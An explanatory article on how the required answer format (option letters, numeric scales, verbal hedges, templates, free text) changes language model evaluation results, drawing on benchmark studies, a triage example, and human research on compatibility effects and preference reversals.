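# How the required answer format changes what a language model draws on

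## What is an answer format, and where can it affect an answer?

An answer format is the form a language model's reply must take: the letter of an option, a number, a phrase such as "quite likely", a filled-in template, or prose. People who test models often choose a format for convenience, since a program can easily mark thousands of letters but not thousands of paragraphs. The choice can change the answer. A model may pick the right letter but give a wrong answer in its own words, or recommend urgent care in prose but a lower tier of care when it has to pick a letter. A format effect is a difference between answers to the same question when only the answer format changes.

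The two formats may have made the model draw on different knowledge, but there are simpler explanations. The list of options may have contained a hint, the model may have put different labels on the same internal assessment, or the grader may have misread the prose answer. Telling these explanations apart requires some understanding of how a model produces an answer.

### How a language model produces an answer

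*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a question, the software splits the prompt into tokens, replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a neural network, which computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should get a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" should too.

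Between the prompt and the probabilities lie many layers of computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), each layer transforms the data into more abstract features, which the network has picked up from examples and no programmer wrote by hand. The list of numbers at a given layer and position in the text is a hidden state. The last step is simple enough to write down. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) splits a model into a network that turns the text so far, *x*, into a final hidden state *h*, and a matrix *U* that turns *h* into one score per token. The probability of token *v* is then

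$$P(v \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_x)_v$$

where softmax makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. An instruction about the format is part of *x*, like any other text in the prompt, so it can alter the hidden state from which the reply starts.

Training on raw text produces a model that continues text, which doesn't necessarily answer a request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a GPT model, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. They can also reward a model for meeting format requirements that a program can check, such as a set length, a reply from a restricted list, or valid JSON (a standard layout for structured data). These checks don't test whether the answer is correct. Following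 a format is therefore partly a separate skill, and a model can be better or worse at it than at the subject of the question.

### Formats and readouts

The answer format determines what the model has to produce. The readout is the quantity the evaluator records as the answer, and one format often allows several possible readouts.

| Answer format | Usual readout | What turns the readout into a score |
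|---|---|---|
| Option letter | The letter in the generated text, or the probability of each letter | A program compares it with the answer key |
| Likelihood of each option's text | The log-probability of each option's wording, adjusted for length | A program takes the highest and compares it with the key |
| Number on a scale | The stated number, or an average of the permitted numbers weighted by their probabilities | A program compares it with a reference value or with real outcomes |
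| Verbal hedge | The phrase | A person, a conversion table or a model judge gives it a value |
| Fixed template | The content of each field | A program reads the fields; prose fields need a judge |
| Free text | The whole reply | A person or a model judge |

A model judge is a language model that grades or classifies another model's answer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge about languages, uses one to decide whether replies to its short-answer questions match an accepted answer. The multiple-choice version requires the model to give only the letter and "Stop exactly after the letter."

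Scoring the likelihood of each option's text is the least familiar of these methods, because the model writes nothing at all. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, illustrate it with a question about which option best describes a renewable energy source. With option letters, the prompt lists coal, oil, solar and natural gas, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. With option texts, the prompt contains the question alone, and a program works out how probable each of the four texts would be as its continuation. Every additional token lowers the total, so Lee and colleagues divide by the number of tokens *n* in option *o*:

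$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(o_k \mid \text{question}, o_1,\dots,o_{k-1})$$

The model never receives the options together, so it cannot eliminate any of them, and a question that begins "Which of the following" no longer makes sense.

Other question types are variants of these. A true/false question is a choice between two options, a fill-in-the-blank question calls for very short free text, and an open question has the model answer in its own words without options. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote the same items in all of these forms as well as multiple choice. Simple rules could usually extract a letter or a true/false verdict, while a panel of three model judges scored the blanks and open questions. Liu and colleagues point out that moving away from multiple choice removes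 shortcuts that the options provide but makes scoring harder, since model judges can be biased and inconsistent.

An evaluator can extract a probability from the model or have the model state one, and these are different measurements. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) takes three readouts of one shopper's case, which may not agree: the probability of "YES" as the first token, the same probability after the model has written a few sentences of reasoning, and a likelihood from 0 to 100 that the model writes out.

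The readout is chosen separately from the prompt. *RAMP* (2026), on tests that combine images and text, distinguishes comparing the lower-case tokens "yes" and "no" from comparing the most probable spelling of each word, capitals included. The model's probabilities are the same either way, but the recorded answer can differ. A readout can also miss the reply the model was about to give. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice item and then asks for a forecast, with only 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 permitted as replies. The model was about to write "A", in answer to the quoted item. The five permitted numbers together held about five trillionths of the probability, but they looked like a forecast after the scoring program rescaled their probabilities to add up to one.

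### One case in five formats

Take an invented message to a health chatbot:

> I'm 41. My left calf has been sore and swollen since yesterday, and I flew home from Singapore on Sunday. I can breathe normally. Do I need to see someone, and how soon?

A swollen calf after a long flight can mean a blood clot in a deep vein, which becomes dangerous if it travels to the lungs.

Suppose first that the evaluator wants a letter and offers four tiers of care: A, monitor at home; B, see a doctor in the next few weeks; C, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours; D, go to an emergency department now. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark with these tiers to look for the format effect inside three models. The model replies "C". The evaluator learns that the model chose C over the other letters, but not by how much or why, nor whether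 its advice was really "today", which falls between C and D. The letter probabilities would help a little. If C had 0.55 and D had 0.43, the evaluator could see the near-tie, but not whether it came from doubt about the leg or about which label fits "today".

On a scale from 0 (no care needed) to 100 (emergency), the model might answer "70". A number can represent a case that falls between two tiers, but it doesn't specify an action, and the evaluator has to choose the cut-off that determines whether 70 counts as C or D. The same number could also mean either a moderately urgent problem or a small chance of a grave one.

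An evaluator who wants the model to express doubt in words could ask how likely it is that this person needs emergency care. The model might answer "possible, but not likely". That answer shows doubt that the letter alone does not, but one reader may take the phrase to mean 10% and another 35%.

A fixed template might have fields for the tier, the main reason and the confidence, which the model could fill in as "C; possible clot in the leg; 65". This format records the reason but still has no place for a question to the patient. It also requires an entry in every field, including a confidence figure that the model might not otherwise have given.

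In free text the reply could be: "See a doctor today to rule out a clot. If you become short of breath or get chest pain, go to an emergency department immediately. Have you had a clot before?" This advice is conditional, so it doesn't match a single letter. It is roughly C if the breathing stays normal and D if it does not. The scorer needs a rule for choosing between them, such as using the main recommendation, which points to C, or the most urgent instruction, which points to D. Conditional replies are common. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by a keyword count, 60% of free-text triage answers made escalation depend on information the model did not have. Another problem with free text is that the model can avoid committing to anything. If a paragraph leaves out a diagnosis, the evaluator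 cannot tell whether the model gave it no weight or simply did not mention it.

### Four places where a format can act

A format can add supplied information, which is content that the prompt would otherwise lack. The list of tiers includes home monitoring as an option but has no option for "today". The labels at the ends of a scale suggest what counts as extreme. In a test of factual knowledge, the list of options may include the correct name when the model would not have produced it unaided.

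A format can also affect retrieval and weighing, meaning which stored facts and features of the case the model uses and how much each counts. For example, a request for an explanation might activate the link between long flights and clots when a request for a single number would not. The normal breathing might also count for more in one format than in the other.

Output mapping is the step that turns an internal representation into a reply in the required format. The same assessment, "today, sooner if breathless", could become C, D or 70. Because the matrix *U* in the formula above is the same in every format, output mapping must also include the later layers that convert an assessment of the leg into a token such as "C" or "See".

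Scoring happens after the model has written its reply. If one judge reads "see a doctor today" as answer C and another reads it as D, the results show a format effect even though the model wrote the same thing.

Only a change in retrieval and weighing is strictly a change in the knowledge that the model draws on. Supplied information adds to that knowledge from outside and may also prompt different retrieval, while output mapping and scoring don't change it. If the model chooses C in one format and recommends sending the patient to the emergency department in another, the disagreement alone does not show that it drew on different facts.

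### Evidence that would tell them apart

The effect of scoring is the easiest to isolate. The evaluator scores the same reply again with a different rule or judge, so any change in the score is due to scoring. Collecting a new reply in a second format doesn't isolate scoring, because the reply itself may also change. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that in their own comparison they cannot fully separate a changed recommendation from a change in how it was scored.

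To control for supplied information, the evaluator can show the four tiers both times and ask once for a letter and once for prose. Any remaining difference cannot come from the presence of the list. To test the effect of the list itself, the evaluator can ask for prose both times and show the list only once. An experiment that varies each factor of the question form independently has a crossed design, but one combination is missing here because the evaluator cannot hide the list and still ask for a letter from it. The closest substitute is to score the likelihood of each option's text, which forces a choice among the same options without showing the model the list.

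The effect of output mapping is visible when only the labels change. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a small model that had learned to answer with capital letters scored 76.1% on a reading test with those letters and 59.3% when symbols replaced them. The questions and the content of the options were the same, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop. Because the model's training was so narrow, the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

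Retrieval and weighing are harder to test, because the evaluator has to vary the case itself. The evaluator can delete the flight from the message in each format and see how much each answer changes. If the prose changes from "today" to "this week" while the letter stays at C, the flight may have counted only in the prose, or four tiers may be too coarse to show the change. Stronger evidence comes from two formats ranking the same cases in opposite orders. An output mapping that only stretches or coarsens a single scale of urgency keeps cases in the same order, apart from ties. If one format reliably ranks the traveller above a patient with chest pain and another ranks them the other way round, such a mapping cannot be the cause, and different weights are the likelier explanation.

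Under the representation shift hypothesis, the format changes how the model internally represents the case before it selects an answer. Researchers can examine this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to test whether some information can be read from them. A linear probe computes ŷ = *Wh* + *b* from a hidden state *h*, where ŷ might be "emergency" or "not an emergency". Bau Lab's *Tutorial* cautions that a probe's success shows the information is accessible in the hidden state but does not prove that the model uses it.

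The order of the prompt matters when researchers compare hidden states across formats. In the models that Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues examined, each position can draw only on earlier text. When the format instruction follows the case, the hidden states over the case must therefore be identical in both formats, so finding them identical is not evidence against a representation shift. Researchers have to include later positions in the comparison or put the instruction before the case. Causal evidence requires an intervention in which researchers copy a hidden state from a run in one format into the matching position of a run in the other and check whether the answer changes.

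## Does multiple choice test the same knowledge as an open question?

Multiple-choice and open questions only partly test the same knowledge. Models usually get more factual questions right when they can choose from a list, and the gap can be large. Sometimes the options help a model recall an answer it could not produce unaided. More often, the evidence suggests that the gain comes from information in the options themselves.

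### Ways to the right letter

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Kazakhstan and offers Astana, Almaty, Tashkent and Bishkek. A model that can recall "Astana" should get this right with or without the list. With the list, a model that can't recall the name may still recognise it. It may also eliminate Tashkent and Bishkek as the capitals of other countries and guess between Astana and Almaty. Or it may use a cue unrelated to Kazakhstan, such as one option being worded more carefully than the others.

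The effect of elimination on a score is easy to work out. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers. On the other questions it eliminates *e* of the *m* options and guesses among the rest. Its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m-e}$$

A model that knows 50% of the answers and can eliminate two of four options on the rest therefore scores 75%. The usual correction for guessing is

$$\hat{k} = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

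which assumes that the model guesses blindly among all *m* options whenever it doesn't know the answer. Applied to a score of 75%, it gives 67%, not 50%. Had the model eliminated nothing, it would have scored 62.5% and the correction would have returned exactly 50%. A longer list doesn't help if the additional options are easy to reject. With ten options, of which the model can eliminate eight, the score is again 75% and the correction gives 72%.

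Whether the extra 17 points are an error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A test of Central Asian geography might reasonably reward knowing that Tashkent is the capital of Uzbekistan. But someone who types the question into a chatbot doesn't list possible answers, so the model has to come up with Astana and Almaty before it can guess between them.

The options also work as feedback. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) noticed that models write longer responses when given options. Typically a model first solves the problem as if it were an open question. If its result isn't on the list, it tries again or checks the options one by one. The options therefore give the model a second chance after a calculation error, which an open question doesn't.

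### The same questions with and without options

A test of news chatbots gives a good estimate of the gap between the two formats for factual questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote five-option questions from same-day BBC stories in six languages and put them to six commercial chatbots with web search. For stories from April 6, 2026, they asked the questions with and without the options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots got 86.9% right with the options and 70.2% to 71.1% right without them, the latter depending on which of three model judges did the grading. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered a smaller set of questions, to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

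Differences between judges can't explain a gap of this size, since all three agreed on 94.7% of the answers. Blind guessing also explains little of it, because the usual correction only lowers 86.9% to 83.6%. If the chatbots chose the right option on every question they had answered correctly without options, they must also have chosen it on about 55% of the remaining questions. That is roughly what they would get by eliminating three of the five options and guessing between the last two. Suzgun and colleagues had tried to prevent this by using wrong options close to the truth, such as slightly wrong figures and quotations from the wrong person.

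In the main multiple-choice test, more than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find the right source on the web. An option can serve as a search term, so part of the gap between the two formats may come from better searches.

Totals like these don't reveal whether the formats agree about individual questions. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, looked at this with recordings that last from ten minutes to more than two hours. They asked each question both ways and had model judges grade the open answers against a list of criteria, which gave a score from 0 to 100. Pooled over five proprietary models, the open answers averaged 53.8 where the model had chosen the right option and 34.1 where it had chosen a wrong one. To summarise how well the choice predicts the open answer, Huang and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC):

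$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(r^{+} > r^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r^{+} = r^{-})$$

Here *r*⁺ is the open-answer score on a random question that the model got right in multiple choice, and *r*⁻ is the score on a random question that it got wrong. A value of 0.5 would mean that the multiple-choice result doesn't predict the open-answer score, and a value of 1 would mean that the two groups are perfectly separated. The result was 0.65. In 19% of the pairs the model clearly succeeded only in multiple choice, and in 6% only in the open answer. It succeeded in both formats in 21% and failed in both in 15%. The rest had partly correct open answers.

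Scoring explains part of this weak link. The criteria also give credit for supporting details, and 92% of those details require a timestamp, so a model can know the answer and still lose points. Questions that ask only for a timestamp avoid this problem. For example, one asked when the first customer testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording. All five models picked 08:12 from a list that also contained 08:24. Without the list, their answers ranged from 01:14 to 08:44, and none came within the five seconds that the judges allowed. Two of the models quoted the testimonial's opening sentence, so they had found the right moment but could not say when it occurred.

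In medical cases, either format can be the harder one. For *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) collected 32 deliberately difficult cases from real patients, nearly all with X-rays or other images, and had physicians grade the responses of seven AI systems. Six scenarios appeared in both formats with the same patient and images, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts. The verdicts differed in 16 pairs, with the system passing only in free text in ten of them and only in multiple choice in the other six.

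This is weaker evidence of a format effect than it looks. Six of the ten free-text-only passes came from a single neck case, which all seven systems passed in free text and only one passed in multiple choice. Without that case, the count is six to four in favour of multiple choice. Sharma and colleagues collected only one response per system and case, and they report that a system sometimes gave a different answer to the same case on another day. Some verdicts would probably have changed if they had asked again in the same format.

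The standard for passing also differed. In free text, the physicians judged whether acting on the answer would be acceptable care. In multiple choice, a system had to pick the designated option and also read the images correctly. The grading notes explain some of the cases where a system passed in one format and failed in the other. A system could pass in free text by describing every reasonable plan, but having to pick one letter revealed that it was hedging. Several of the wrong options were also answers that systems had given in free text, so the list contained mistakes these systems tend to make. But the list helped in a case with several leg injuries. In free text, most systems missed the second fracture or failed to diagnose the injury at all. Only two passed, compared with four when given options.

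### What the options give away

Researchers can measure how much the answer options reveal by removing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four models that are now old and three benchmarks: ARC (science questions), MMLU (questions on 57 academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a short text). Given only the options, the models did better than always choosing the most frequent answer letter in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 33 percentage points.

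Memorised test questions were probably not the reason. When Balepur and colleagues kept the question but left the options blank, or printed the correct answer four times, the models rarely beat the same baseline. To find out whether the models could recognise the correct option on its own, the researchers had them judge each option separately as true or false. A model that accepted three options, one of them correct, got a third of a point. On ARC and MMLU the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together. Comparing the options must therefore have helped, as it would if one option were an even number and the other three were odd.

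A model that picks the correct option without seeing the question is not always using a shallow trick, because it can sometimes reconstruct the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had one model guess the missing ARC question and then answer its own guess. In 43 cases, the model guessed a question that the options could answer and then chose the correct option. In 42% of those cases, the guess had the same meaning as the original question.

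Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with a small model that they trained to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Chance | Correct from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| MMMU-Pro (image questions) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro extended MMLU from four options to ten, which should make guessing harder, but a language model wrote the additional wrong options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by models are easier to tell apart from correct ones. HellaSwag fits this explanation, since people wrote its correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

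A model can't already know the answers to questions about a fictional subject. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex, had language models write textbooks about it, and then had the same models write exam questions from them. The models that took the exam had never seen the textbooks, yet they averaged 64% on questions with four options. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, which is about chance. The usual correction for guessing would still imply that the average model knew 52% of the answers.

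Griot and colleagues then tested one model, DeepSeek-V3, without the questions. It scored 46.5% from the options alone, compared with 70.1% when it also had the question. In its written reasoning, it applied what is true of real autoimmune diseases to the fictional one, and it preferred options with specific wording because "highly specific answers" are often correct in exams. None of this is knowledge of the Glianorex, though some of it is sensible inference from general medical knowledge. The main weakness is that language models wrote the questions, so the correct options may carry stylistic cues that would be absent from questions written by a physician.

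Even filtering doesn't remove all such cues. Huang and colleagues discarded every audio question that a model could answer from the question and options alone, and GPT-5.4 still got 40.9% of the remaining four-option questions right without the audio. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, chatbots got 51% to 61% of five-option news questions right, although the news was more recent than their training data. Background knowledge explains some of these answers. One question, for example, asked when a Turkish district became independent of its neighbour.

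A model that can exploit the options doesn't necessarily do so when it can also read the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect such reliance and found no sign of it in 12 models that saw both the question and the options. They conclude that models don't reach the top of leaderboards just by exploiting the options. The fictional exam differs because a model with no relevant knowledge has little besides the options to use. Cues probably matter most on the questions that a model can't answer, which also produce the gap between the formats.

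### Letters, option texts and the order of the list

Scoring the option texts instead of the letters changes what the test measures. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on 22 models and eight benchmarks, without example questions in the prompt. The models averaged 63.6% on MMLU with letters and 40.1% with option texts, but on HellaSwag they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with option texts.

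Lee and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the tasks. Many MMLU questions require comparing the options, which only the letter format allows. In HellaSwag, the task is to find the most likely continuation of a text, which models learn to predict in their initial training. In the letter format, the model has to compare four continuations and then give the letter of the best one. Worked examples in the prompt reduce the mismatch, but even ten often don't remove it.

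The HellaSwag result is a clear case of output mapping. A letter score of 34.4% is not far above chance, yet the same models assign the highest likelihood to the correct ending in most cases, so they have information that separates the endings. It is less certain that this information amounts to common sense, because likelihood also depends on style. The cues that let a small model reach 87% without the context can therefore directly affect the likelihood score.

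Models also favour certain positions in a list whatever the options contain. Evaluators can control for this by asking the question several times and rotating the options, but other details of the layout still matter. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions about images, controlling for the order of the options and varying the labels and punctuation in 48 ways. On one dataset, a change of layout moved a model from second-last place to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points. They traced part of the problem to how the software splits text into tokens. For some models "(A)" becomes "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which the model has to produce, never appears in the prompt. Differences in accuracy caused by layout don't reflect a lack of knowledge.

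### The case for keeping multiple choice

The strongest practical argument for multiple choice is that a program can mark it objectively. The marking isn't flawless, since 9.2% of the errors in the news test came from chatbots that had found the right information but formatted their replies badly. But these mistakes are easy to find, whereas a model judge can misgrade a fluent paragraph without anyone noticing.

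How often that happens depends heavily on whether the judge is given the correct answer. In the version with a reference answer, which Chandak and colleagues call "answer matching", the tested model answers without options, and the judge only decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with a trusted grading, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On hard mathematics problems, where a program could supply the trusted grading, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 as a judge without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference.

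On two harder benchmarks with human-graded answers, leading models judged answers without a reference answer. More than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct. Such a judge inflates the open-question score and makes the gap between open-question and multiple-choice scores look smaller than it is.

Answer matching requires a question that makes sense without its options and has a single correct answer. More than half of the questions that Chandak and colleagues examined in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, did not meet this requirement, and the rest were skewed towards science and mathematics. The researchers did not test whether a model could fool the judge with vague answers or several answers at once, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice results as a safeguard. In medicine, model judges still require expert oversight, according to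 *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026).

Another defence of multiple choice is that it may rank models correctly even if it overstates what they know. The news test supports this, but its chatbots' scores were far apart, from 69% to about 96% over the full two weeks of multiple-choice questions. The weaker chatbots also tended to lose more without options, which widened the gaps. Rankings of closely matched models are less stable. On the usable questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, Chandak and colleagues found that several open-weight models fell in the ranking when they had to answer without options, while some proprietary chat models rose.

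Rosenthal and colleagues compared the two rankings of their seven models with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and only 0.09 on a third. With seven models these values are imprecise, but they are too low to assume that a ranking from one format holds in the other. Multiple choice can also fail to separate models. On the 11 multiple-choice cases in ClinEdge, six of the seven systems had the same score.

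### When does the gap show different knowledge?

A correct open answer followed by a wrong letter is more informative than the reverse. It has fewer possible causes, because a model rarely produces a specific fact by chance, whereas it can pick a correct letter for many reasons, including luck. In one of the audio questions, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, and four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong option. Those four had the information, so they must have failed in weighing the options or in turning their assessment into a letter. A low multiple-choice score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either.

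For the more common direction, the timestamp question is the best evidence that a format can change what a model retrieves. Given four candidate times, a model can check what happens in the recording at each one. The models presumably still needed the recording to choose 08:12 over 08:24. In the Glianorex exam, the models had no knowledge of the organ to retrieve, so their high scores must come from the wording of the questions and options and from general medical knowledge.

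Most factual tests lie somewhere between these two cases. Showing the options one at a time is one way to find out where. A model that recognises the right answer should still accept it and reject the others, while one that relied on comparing the options should do worse. Chandak and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems, counting a question as correct only if the model judged every option correctly. The score, which had been well above the open-answer result of 52%, fell to about 50%. This suggests that most of the advantage came from seeing the options side by side, although the strict scoring rule accounts for some of the fall.

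Even though the two totals were nearly identical, the model did not succeed on the same questions with both methods. Scott's π between the one-at-a-time verdicts and the open answers was only 0.43, which at these scores means the two methods disagreed on nearly three questions in ten. Checking a proposed solution and producing one seem to be partly separate abilities.

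## Does a score weigh evidence differently from a comparison?

Many tasks, such as deciding which applicant to interview or which of two replies is better, supply all the facts and ask a model to weigh them rather than recall an answer. The evaluator can ask the model to score each item or to choose between them, and the model may rank the items differently depending on which it is asked to do.

The answer format can change how much weight people give each fact. Language models also give different verdicts when they score options than when they compare them, but much of that difference comes from how coarsely they use the scale. The results of one experiment with model judges are hard to explain that way. A direct test would estimate how heavily a model weighs each attribute in two answer formats, and no published study appears to have done this.

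### The compatibility principle

The hypothesis comes from research on human judgement. According to the compatibility principle, people give an attribute more weight when it matches the scale they respond on. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, tested this by asking 77 Stanford students to make predictions about 12 large American companies. The students saw each company's 1986 market value, in billions of dollars, and its 1987 rank by profit. Half of them predicted the company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by that value. Both groups were predicting the same thing from the same facts, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

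To see how much each fact counted, the researchers fitted an equation to the average predictions of each group:

$$\hat{y}_i = \alpha D_i + \beta R_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Here *D* is the company's earlier market value and *R* its profit rank, both on a standardised scale where higher is better, and λ is the share of the weight on market value. The value of λ was 0.64 when students predicted dollars and 0.32 when they predicted ranks. This difference changed the order of some companies. Chevron had the higher market value and Dow Chemical the better profit rank. On average, students predicted a higher dollar value for Chevron ($21.3 billion to $20.5 billion) but a better rank for Dow (26th to 30th).

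For example, suppose company A scores 1.0 on money and 0.2 on rank, and company B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If money counts twice as much as rank, A wins with 2 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 against B's 2 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.7. With equal weights, B wins by 1.3 to 1.2. The facts about both companies stay the same, but B wins whenever the weight on money is less than 7/6 of the weight on rank.

Slovic and colleagues offer two reasons why matching should matter. Converting a fact into different units takes extra mental work, which may reduce the fact's influence, and the response scale may draw attention to facts in the same units. A simpler possibility is that people start from the number already in the right units and adjust it too little, which is known as anchoring.

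One study tested whether anchoring explains why people give more weight to evidence in the same format as their answer. People predicted students' results in a history course from a letter grade in one course and a class rank in another. When they had to state a predicted grade or rank, those predicting grades favoured the student with the better letter grade 58% of the time, compared with 42% for those predicting ranks. In a second version, people only had to pick which of two students would get the higher grade, or the higher rank, and the figures were 56% and 49%. The gap shrank from 16 points to 7 when people had no number to adjust, so anchoring probably explains a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

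### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The principle became important because it could explain preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes a study that offered people two bets, an 8/9 chance of winning $4 and a 1/9 chance of winning $40. When they had to choose, 71% took the likelier small win. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 67% asked more for the rarer large win. At least 38% must therefore have reversed their preference.

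In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed a model called contingent weighting, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the kind of response. For a bet with probability *P* of winning an amount *X*, it can be written as

$$V = \log P + w \log X$$

where *w* is the weight of the prize and may differ between choosing and pricing. For the two bets above, the likelier small win comes out ahead as long as *w* is below log 8 / log 10, or about 0.90. A person with a weight of 0.8 when choosing and 1.0 when pricing will therefore reverse. According to Slovic and colleagues, a fit to the answers of 179 people gave a higher weight in pricing for 87% of them. Reversals also fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and holidays, which are harder to match with a price in dollars.

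People price bets one at a time but choose between them side by side, so prices and choices could disagree because each bet is priced alone or because the price is in dollars. Slovic and colleagues separated the two explanations with delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but gave it the higher price only 25% of the time. A new group rated each payment's attractiveness from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. They chose the earlier payment 75% of the time and rated it higher 76% of the time. In this experiment, scores given one at a time agreed with choices unless the scores were amounts of money.

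That agreement does not hold everywhere. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose than when they named equivalent amounts of money, with ratings in between. This prominence effect was much stronger than scale compatibility in decisions without risk. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) also found reversals between choice and valuation, for both lotteries and delayed payments, but a change to the task could eliminate them. Compatibility is therefore only one cause of the reversals.

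### Different weights or a different calculation?

People may also reverse their preferences because they combine the facts differently. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, divide a judgement into three steps: turning each fact into a subjective value, combining the values, and turning the result into a response. Contingent weighting puts the change in the first step. Mellers and colleagues put it in the second. In their theory, people add when they rate a bet and multiply when they price it:

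$$\text{rating} = J(c\,s + u), \qquad \text{price} = J^{*}(s \cdot u)$$

where *s* is the subjective probability, *u* is the subjective value of the prize, *c* is a constant that puts the two on a common scale, and *J* and *J*\* are order-preserving conversions into a response. If *c* is 1, a bet with *s* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.1 has a sum of 1.0 and a product of 0.09. Another with *s* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.5 has a sum of 0.8 and a product of 0.15. The first bet gets the higher rating and the second the higher price, even though both values are the same in each task.

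To test this, Mellers and colleagues combined six probabilities with six prizes and had separate groups rate or price all 36 bets. A better chance of winning raised ratings by roughly the same amount whatever the prize, but it raised prices more when the prize was large. The researchers then rescaled both sets of answers so that the effects of probability and prize added together. Contingent weighting predicts a straight-line relationship between the two sets of rescaled effects, but the relationship was curved, as the change-of-process theory predicts. The 1988 experiment could not have detected this because it did not vary probability and prize independently.

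The rule people use also depends on the other bets they see. Adding implies, absurdly, that a bet with a prize of zero becomes more attractive as the chance of "winning" rises. When Mellers and colleagues included bets with zero and very small prizes, the share of people whose ratings looked additive fell from 67% to 37%.

In both theories, the format effect arises in retrieval and weighing, broadly understood. Mellers and colleagues also tested a third, expression theory, which places the effect in the last step, corresponding to output mapping in a language model. Their data contradicted it. This is strong evidence about bets but weaker evidence about the company predictions, which involved no probabilities to multiply.

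### Model judges that score or compare

Language models used as judges provide the most evidence on scoring and comparison. A judge can score one response at a time or receive two and pick the better one. Comparison changes more than the answer format, because it also puts a second response in the prompt, which the judge can use as a reference point.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so the two responses got the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. Counting each tie as a coin flip, GPT-5 agreed with the reference labels on which response was better 60.5% of the time when scoring and 80.6% when comparing.

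Most of this gap comes from the ties. Scoring was right on 75.2% of the pairs it didn't tie. If it had been equally accurate on the rest, the gap would have shrunk from 20 points to about 5. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were equal but the reference labels favoured one response. GPT-5's comparisons were 78.5% accurate on those pairs, which is direct evidence that it could distinguish many of the tied responses. Landesberg concludes that much of the problem is coarse output, not an inability to tell the responses apart. However, GPT-5 may have noticed some differences only when it saw both responses, and this experiment can't rule that out.

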